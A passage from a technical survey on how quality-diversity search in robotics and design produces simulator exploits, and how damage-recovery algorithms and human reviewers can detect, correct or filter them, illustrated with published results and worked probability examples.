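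A designer worried about exploits still can't choose axes at random, because an exploit can displace sound gaits during the search. A broken leg, by contrast, harms gaits after the search has finished, and a varied archive will usually contain some that depend less on that leg.

### From broken legs to simulator exploits

Cully and colleagues tested damage rather than exploits, but the same update should also lower the predictions for a family of simulator exploits, because it uses only the difference between simulated and real speeds, whatever the cause. Suppose gaits A and B in the example are two versions of a glitch that gains energy from the simulated floor, and C is an ordinary walk. If A again reaches only 0.05 metres a second on the robot, every number in the table stays the same. One failed trial lowers the prediction for B, and the robot tries the walk next.

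Some results support this reasoning indirectly. The undamaged robot had only the reality gap to correct for, and it settled on a gait in a median of 3 trials and 24 seconds. In simulation, a robot missing one leg used an archive built on flat ground to find gaits faster than 0.2 metres a second in fewer than 15 trials on slopes of up to 10 degrees in either direction. The results of neither experiment show whether any rejected gaits were exploits, so a direct test would still need an archive containing known exploits.

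This update raises the predictions for a gait's neighbours if the gait does better on the robot than in the simulator, whereas the transferability approach penalises gaps between the two in either direction.

The method needs an accurate measurement on the physical robot, but this robot's camera could give false readings when the robot flipped over. If gait A had flipped the robot and the camera had reported 1.9 metres, just under the two-metre cut-off, the recorded speed would have been 0.38 metres a second. That is more than 90% of every predicted speed, so the robot would have stopped after one trial and kept a gait that didn't work. An exploit of the score itself, such as one of Sims's towers, would also survive, because the measured score would be close to the prediction and the correction would be close to zero.

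The archive must also contain at least one sound family of elites. The arm failed in some runs because no stored position suited the damage, and a walking robot with an archive full of exploits would also have no suitable elite to fall back on. The stopping rule would not reveal the problem. If every elite really moves at 0.05 metres a second, each failed trial lowers more predictions until the highest is below about 0.055, when the robot meets the 90% rule and stops. A designer should therefore also set a minimum acceptable speed and treat a run that ends below it as a failure.

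Even when the archive holds a sound gait, the robot may not reach it. If twenty unrelated glitches in distant parts of the archive all have higher simulated speeds, each trial lowers the predictions for only one glitch and the gaits similar to it, and the robot uses up its 20 trials before trying the sound gait. The robot can also pass over a sound gait because it resembles an exploit. A walk with a simulated speed of 0.30 and a similarity of 0.9 to the failed gait A would drop to a predicted −0.015 metres a second, so the robot would probably never try it. Axes that place exploits far from sound gaits would help here too, by making the two less similar.

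### Learning without going back to the start

After each trial of Intelligent Trial and Error, someone has to return the robot to its starting position. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016) removed this requirement by letting the robot learn while it travels. The method, RTE, starts from a repertoire with one three-second action for each place the robot might reach. Two runs of MAP-Elites each produced about 1,500 such actions for a six-legged robot.

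Gaussian processes then predict where each action will really take the robot. A planner simulates many sequences of actions, with outcomes drawn from these predictions, and looks for a sequence likely to reach the target without hitting an obstacle. The robot performs the first action, updates the predictions and plans again.

RTE thus corrects an action's label instead of marking the action as bad. If damage makes a forward gait veer right, the robot can use that gait to turn right. A simulator exploit might become useful in the same way if it moves the robot predictably and safely.

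In simulation, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues measured recovery by dividing the number of actions the intact robot needed to reach a target by the number the damaged robot needed. In one case the intact robot needed 7.70 actions and the damaged robot needed 9.93, a recovery of 78%. Across three kinds of damage and two repertoires on flat ground, RTE recovered 58% to 78% of the robot's ability, compared with 38% to 67% for planning with the uncorrected repertoire. A third method, which learned from scratch over all 36 control parameters, did not reach a target within 100 actions.

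Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues then removed a middle leg from the physical robot and ran each method five times in each of two arenas. RTE needed a median of 13 actions per target in one arena and 18 in the other, compared with 28 and 25 without learning. They attribute the larger benefit of learning on the physical robot than in simulation to its having to correct for the reality gap as well as the damage. This result also indirectly supports using such corrections against simulator errors. However, the robot's position came from an external motion-capture system, which a robot in the field would lack.

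RTE can choose only from actions that the earlier search found. It stores one action per destination, so if that action is an exploit, the robot has to reach that destination by a different sequence of actions. The computation grows with the cube of the number of trials, which limits the robot to a few hundred trials.

### Several repertoires, and several ways to do each thing

One response is to prepare more than one repertoire. Kaushik, Desreumaux and Mouret (2019), in *Adaptive Prior Selection for Repertoire-based Online Adaptation in Robotics*, point out that a single repertoire may contain nothing that works in the robot's current situation, and that misleading predictions slow it down. Their algorithm, APROL, starts with repertoires built for different situations, such as a missing leg or a slippery floor, each with its own Gaussian process. At every step, APROL chooses an action based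 on how well each repertoire's predictions have matched the results so far and how close the action should bring the robot to its goal.

APROL needed less interaction time than RTE and several single-repertoire methods on two simulated tasks, pushing unfamiliar objects with an arm and walking to a goal with a damaged six-legged robot. Kaushik and colleagues also demonstrated it on a damaged physical robot. They did not test it on exploits, but a designer could try to guard against them by building each repertoire in a different physics engine. A repertoire full of one engine's exploits would predict the real results badly, and APROL would tend to choose from the others. Repertoires built in the same engine for different floors or injuries might all contain the same exploit.

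Allard, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Online Damage Recovery for Physical Robots with Hierarchical Quality-Diversity*, instead give the robot several ways to perform each skill. They observe that Intelligent Trial and Error stores many ways to perform one skill, whereas RTE stores many skills with only one way to perform each. Their algorithm, Hierarchical Trial and Error, combines the two by stacking repertoires in three layers. The bottom layer moves a single leg. The middle layer combines leg movements into short walks and stores alternative versions of them. The top layer chains three of these walks to reach a destination.

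In the hardest maze tests, the method needed 20% fewer actions than the best alternative in simulation and 43% fewer on a physical robot with a missing leg. It also had 78% fewer complete failures. The robot had never trained with damage. If a walk fails because it relied on an exploit, the robot can replace it with another from the middle layer and keep the rest of its plan. But the layers share parts, so if a leg movement in the bottom layer relied on a simulator bug, every walk that used it could fail.

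### Recovering without an archive

A robot can also recover by diagnosing its damage. Verma, Nair and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots*, object that archive-based methods need several physical trials and a lot of computation. They trained one neural network to identify the damage after a single trial, and another to walk with that damage. The first network compares the robot's sensor readings with those from a simulation of a healthy robot. It can identify only the kinds of damage it was trained on. With two kinds of damage per leg and at most two damaged legs, a six-legged robot has 73 possible states, none of which represents an error in the simulator.

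*Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (Farghdani and Chhabra, 2025) finds a new gait for a damaged robot without using an archive or physical trials. Given a list of the legs that no longer work, the method first chooses an order for lifting the remaining legs that keeps at least three feet on the ground. It then runs an evolutionary search over 14 parameters in a detailed model of the damaged robot. The score rewards forward distance and penalises sideways drift, turning and rocking. The search takes less than an hour, and the only preparation needed is building the model.

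The results were tested on a physical six-legged robot in trials of ten seconds each. The table gives averages over ten solutions for each kind of damage.

| Missing legs | Forward distance before (cm) | Forward distance after (cm) | Turn after (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg 1 | fell over | 69.5 | 4.3 |
| Leg 4 | 26.6 | 66.9 | 13.0 |
| Legs 1 and 6 | fell over | 28.1 | 19.5 |
| Legs 3 and 4 | 1.5 | 52.7 | 5.8 |

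These speeds are lower than those of Cully and colleagues' robot, but the two robots differ too much for a fair comparison. Farghdani and Chhabra's search starts after the damage and can find gaits that no archive contains, whereas Intelligent Trial and Error needs two weeks of simulation beforehand and then recovers in about a minute. Farghdani and Chhabra also avoid testing poor gaits on the robot, since each trial could damage it further.

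Skipping those trials risks deploying an exploit, because the robot relies on the gait with the highest simulated score. The penalties for turning and rocking may exclude some exploits, but they would not exclude a gait that moves smoothly in a straight line in simulation only because the model gets friction wrong. Farghdani and Chhabra found that the real robot travelled somewhat less far than the model predicted, and they list the model's simplified friction among the likely causes. If a gait failed completely, the method as described would have no other gait ready and no step for learning from the failure.

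## Leaving the final choice to human designers

A damaged robot can choose a new gait by measuring its speed, but a person watching might notice that speed was the wrong thing to measure, which those measurements can't show. The main argument for leaving the final choice to people is that they often recognise faults on sight that they could not have written into the score beforehand. They may still miss some faults, and they can't look closely at thousands of elites.

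### Rock layers that no geologist would accept

In a seismic survey, geologists set off an explosion near the surface and record the echoes. From these they try to work out how fast sound travels through each part of the ground, which reveals the structure of the rock. Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Using Domain Knowledge in Evolutionary System Identification*, describe an evolutionary search for underground layouts that would explain a set of echoes. The search scored each layout by semblance, a standard geological measure of how well the processed echoes line up horizontally, as they should if the layout is right.

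The search produced layouts with very high scores, but they were chaotic piles of angular rocks, and an expert rejected them at once. Lehman and colleagues report the expert's comment that the layouts "cannot be thought as a solution" by anyone with even slight experience of seismic data. The original paper, *Evolutionary Algorithms as fitness function debuggers* (Mansanne, Carrère and colleagues, 1999), calls them obviously absurd in physical terms, although they met the criterion almost perfectly.

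The researchers had generated the echoes from an artificial layout, so they knew the right answer. Some of the absurd layouts scored higher than the true one, so a better optimiser would not have helped. On a real survey nobody knows the true layout, and the researchers would have depended much more on somebody noticing that the results made no sense.

Geologists had also recommended the criterion, because they thought it more robust than the alternative. They were better at judging finished layouts than at judging the formula. Schoenauer and Sebag could name some of the rules experts rely on. For example, sound speed doesn't jump sharply between neighbouring blocks, and deep rock can't have a low speed. But they found it very difficult to build such knowledge into the search.

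They fixed the problem with a second score, which compared the recorded echoes with a simulation of those each layout would produce. This score was too slow to use all the time, so the search alternated between five to ten generations using semblance and two to five using the slower score. This eliminated the absurd layouts, and the best results had an average error of about 12%. Expert judgment was useful for finding the fault, but a program could then do most of the rejecting.

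### Showing one design from each group

An archive usually holds far too many designs for a person to examine closely. Hagg, Asteroth and Bäck (2018), in *Prototype Discovery using Quality-Diversity*, reduce the number by grouping similar designs and showing one from each group, called its prototype. Their method works in rounds:

1. Run a QD algorithm to fill an archive.
2. Place the designs on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, a technique that keeps designs with similar parameters close together.
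3. Find dense clusters on the map and treat each as a group.
4. Show the designer the member of each group that is closest to all the others. (An average of the group's parameters might not be a workable design.)
5. Start the next search from all the members of the group whose prototype the designer picks.

Hagg and colleagues tried this on a car's side mirror with 51 adjustable parameters. The archive had 256 cells, and each round produced about 19 prototypes on average. At five seconds each, a designer could view the prototypes in about a minute and a half, compared with 21 minutes for a full archive. They also tested the method on the cross-section of a wing. Searches that started from a chosen group found designs closer to its prototype than an unguided search did, and the designs performed about as well. Some designs still ended up near unchosen groups.

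A prototype can misrepresent its group if exploits and intended solutions have similar parameters. Suppose a group contains 24 sound gaits and 6 glitches. The prototype will probably be sound, and a designer who picks it selects the whole group, so the next search also starts from the six glitches. If the group had 24 glitches and 6 sound gaits, the designer would probably see a glitch and reject the group, losing the sound gaits. Hagg and colleagues mention that the highest-scoring member could represent the group instead. This would reveal exploits more reliably, since they often have the highest scores, but it would tell the designer less about the rest of the group.

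### Steering the next search

Starting from the chosen designs doesn't stop a search from wandering back to the rejected ones. Hagg, Asteroth and Bäck (2019), in *Modeling User Selection in Quality Diversity*, therefore added a penalty based on the designer's choices. Let s be a candidate's distance on the map from the nearest chosen design, and r its distance from the nearest rejected one. Its drift and adjusted score are

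d = s / (s + r)

f′ = f·(1 − w·d),

where w sets the strength of the penalty. The drift is 0 for a chosen design and 1 for a rejected one.

In an invented example, suppose the designer of the walking robot has chosen the sound gaits and rejected the glitches, and w = 1. A new trot at 34 centimetres a second has s = 1 and r = 4, so its drift is 0.2 and its adjusted score is 27.2. An obvious glitch at 50 centimetres a second has a drift of 0.9, so its adjusted score is only 5. But a gentler glitch at 42 centimetres a second, whose parameters resemble those of a chosen gait, might have a drift of only 0.3. Its adjusted score would then be 29.4, higher than the trot's.

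Hagg and colleagues tested the penalty in a maze whose inner ring had three exits. The score favoured short paths, whichever exit they used. A fixed rule stood in for the user and selected every path that left the inner ring through one particular exit. The table gives the median share of solutions that used the right and wrong exits afterwards. Some paths never left the ring, so the two shares may not add up to 100%.

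| Method | Planned paths: right exit | Planned paths: wrong exit | Robot controllers: right exit | Robot controllers: wrong exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 33% | 66% | 33% | 66% |
| Penalty only | 58% | 39% | 60% | 39% |
| Starting from chosen solutions | 65% | 18% | 44% | 52% |
| Both | 72% | 7% | 60% | 36% |

The method worked less well for controllers because a small change to a neural network can send the robot through a different exit. The map groups controllers by the similarity of their parameters, so neighbouring controllers can behave quite differently. Hagg and colleagues suggest comparing behaviour instead. A designer who wants to exclude exploits has the same problem whenever a tiny change in parameters turns a normal gait into an exploit.

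The best value of w also depends on the task. It was 10 for the planned paths and 200 for the controllers, which a designer could hardly have guessed. The algorithm still accepts a heavily penalised solution if its cell is empty, on the grounds that engineers at an early stage would rather see something than nothing. Rejected exploits can therefore return wherever the search finds no competitor. Hagg and colleagues propose displaying the drift of each elite, which would at least mark these exploits.

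### Arranging the archive for browsing

A designer can have the search produce an archive that is easier to browse, instead of grouping designs afterwards. Neighbouring cells in an ordinary archive may contain designs that look nothing alike, because the axes fix only a few of their features. In *Smooth solution space exploration by introducing local similarity search*, Ricchiuti, Saunders and Hagg rewarded solutions for resembling their neighbours. In one test, the archive sorted colours by saturation and brightness but not hue, so a red could sit beside a green. When the score favoured hues close to those in the seven nearest cells, the archive formed patches of similar colour. Ricchiuti and colleagues report that, under the right conditions, rewarding similarity kept the diversity and performance of ordinary MAP-Elites.

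A smooth archive makes families of designs easier to see, including families of exploits. But rewarding solutions for resembling their neighbors could help an exploit spread, because a copy in the next cell would earn extra credit. Smoothing could also hide the abrupt changes between cells that help a designer notice an exploit. Rearranging the finished archive on the screen would avoid both problems, since it doesn't affect which solutions survive.

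### Editing designs during the search

A designer can also step in while the search is running. *Assessing the Effects of Interacting with MAP-Elites* (Alvarez, Font and colleagues, 2021) studies a tool for designing rooms in a dungeon game. The designer edits a room by hand while an algorithm called Interactive Constrained MAP-Elites suggests alternatives. Each edited room joins the population and changes the score, which rewards rooms whose proportions of walls, enemies and treasure suit the designer's current version. The designer can choose two of seven axes, such as symmetry and difficulty, and change that choice at any time.

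Alvarez and colleagues recorded three design sessions and replayed them with every pair of axes, running 100 generations after each edit. On average, the new rooms after an edit covered about 27% of the space of possible designs, and their average score stayed above 0.9 out of 1. In one session, the search left half of the space empty for several steps. At the twelfth step, the designer's room became hard enough to fall in the empty half, and the algorithm then began to produce high-scoring rooms there too.

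Designers' edits could help when exploits have taken over an archive, because a designer can build one sound solution by hand and let the search work from it. In ordinary MAP-Elites, any exploit with a higher score would replace that solution in its cell. Edits have more influence in the dungeon tool because they change the score itself. But a designer who accepted a suggestion with a hidden flaw would also steer the search towards more rooms like it.

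### Images that won an award

These experiments tested whether a search follows a person's choices. They did not test whether people choose well, because Hagg and colleagues used fixed rules in place of users and Alvarez and colleagues replayed recordings. People did judge QD results in the QDHF image study, but they compared whole sets of pictures and were not asked to look for exploits. The cybersecurity experts who checked the Rainbow Teaming prompts came closer to looking for exploits, since they rejected some prompts that an automated judge had accepted.

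In another case, independent judges assessed what researchers had picked from an archive. Jeff Clune's team at the University of Wyoming built an "innovation engine", which evolved images to satisfy a classifier with 1,000 categories, much like the search that produced the fooling images. According to Communications of the ACM, the team chose a handful of results that seemed to be interesting interpretations of their categories, such as a beacon or a prison cell. They entered these in the university's annual juried student exhibition, which accepted 35.5% of submissions and gave awards to 21.3%. The images were accepted and won an award. Clune supposed the judges never considered that a computer might have made them.

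This shows that people can find something valuable in an archive whose score measures something else. The classifier's confidence had little to do with artistic merit, and the judges could like the picture without recognising a prison cell in it. An image may suit a designer who wants art even if it would be an exploit for one who wants recognisable objects.

The award is not evidence about the images the team left out. If they picked five from an archive of 1,000, the judges never saw the other 995, which could all have been worthless. The award also isn't strong evidence of the team's skill at choosing, since about one submission in five won an award. To measure that skill, the team could also have entered five images picked at random and the five with the highest classifier confidence.

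### How many exploits get past a reviewer

Suppose an archive has 100 elites, of which 60 are exploits. A reviewer rejects 80% of the exploits and none of the sound elites. Then 12 exploits and 40 sound elites pass, so 12/52, or about 23%, of what passes is still exploits. In general, if a share e of the elites are exploits, and the reviewer rejects a share r of the exploits and a share q of the sound elites, the share of exploits among those that pass is

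e(1 − r) / [e(1 − r) + (1 − e)(1 − q)].

The table keeps e at 60% and varies the reviewer's accuracy.

| Situation | Exploits rejected | Sound elites rejected | Exploits among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all exploits look wrong | 95% | 0% | 7% |
| Original example | 80% | 0% | 23% |
| Half of the exploits look right | 50% | 0% | 43% |
| Most exploits look right | 20% | 0% | 55% |
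| Suspicious reviewer | 80% | 50% | 38% |
| Exploits look better than sound elites | 20% | 50% | 71% |

The last reviewer does worse than a random choice, which would pick an exploit 60% of the time. A reviewer who rejects no sound elites would have to catch more than 96% of the exploits to pick one less than 5% of the time.

A second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each exploit has an independent 20% chance of passing each review, only 2.4 of the original 60 pass both on average, and exploits drop from 23% of the passing designs to about 6%. If instead 48 of the exploits look obviously wrong and the other 12 look normal, both reviewers pass the same 12, and the share stays at 23%. A force measurement or a second simulator would probably help more than a second reviewer.

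Grouping the elites also changes the calculation. If the 60 exploits are variants of three glitches and the 40 sound elites fall into ten groups, the reviewer sees 13 prototypes, only 3 of them exploits. With the same 80% rejection rate, exploits make up about 6% of the groups that pass. This assumes that no group contains both exploits and sound elites. If each exploit worked differently, grouping would reduce the number of sound choices but not the number of exploits.

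The designer still has to pick one elite from those that pass. In the original example, a random pick has a 23% chance of being an exploit. Picking the highest scorer is much riskier, because the 12 exploits that pass may all outscore the sound elites.

### Tired reviewers and misleading displays

A reviewer may also become less careful as a session goes on. If exploits are spread evenly through the archive and the reviewer rejects 90% of them in the first half but only 50% in the second, about 31% of what passes will be exploits. Prototypes reduce the work, and showing the most suspicious elites first lets the reviewer judge them while still fresh.

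Planting known exploits among the elites would help measure how often the reviewer catches them. If the reviewer catches 16 of 20, the estimated rejection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 58% to 92%. If 60% of the archive's elites are exploits, that interval means exploits would make up between 11% and 38% of the elites that pass review. The test also covers only kinds of exploit that somebody has already found, and unfamiliar ones may be harder to spot.

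People tend to judge what they can see, so they may miss the foot-force glitch on video. Appearance can also count against sound solutions, as it did with Hodjat's short rules. The designer can run a quick test before rejecting a solution for looking odd.

The display also affects the choice. Hagg and colleagues found 4 groups on average when they grouped wing designs by their original parameters, and 10 when they used the t-SNE map. The t-SNE groups were much better separated, so the extra prototypes were probably worth seeing. A designer shown only four prototypes would have chosen from a different set without knowing it. Repeating t-SNE can also produce a different map, so the 2019 method trains a model to keep the positions fixed after the designer has chosen. Comparing two groupings and opening a few random members of a group before accepting it would make the choice depend less on one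 display.

### When every elite is an exploit

A reviewer can't choose well from an archive that contains only exploits. If all 100 elites are exploits and the reviewer rejects 80, the remaining 20 look like a shortlist of sound designs. The reviewer may also be more lenient than usual, having no sound elite to compare them with. The methods for steering a search don't help much either, because they need at least one good design to start from.

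The reviewer should therefore be free to reject everything and have at least one reference solution known to be sound, even if it scores badly. For the walking robot, this could be a slow hand-designed trot. If the trot scores far below every elite in its cell, the designer can compare how they move and look for the reason. The trot can also seed a new search, but the same exploits will probably return unless the designer first changes the score or the simulator, as the geologists' collaborators did when they added a second score.
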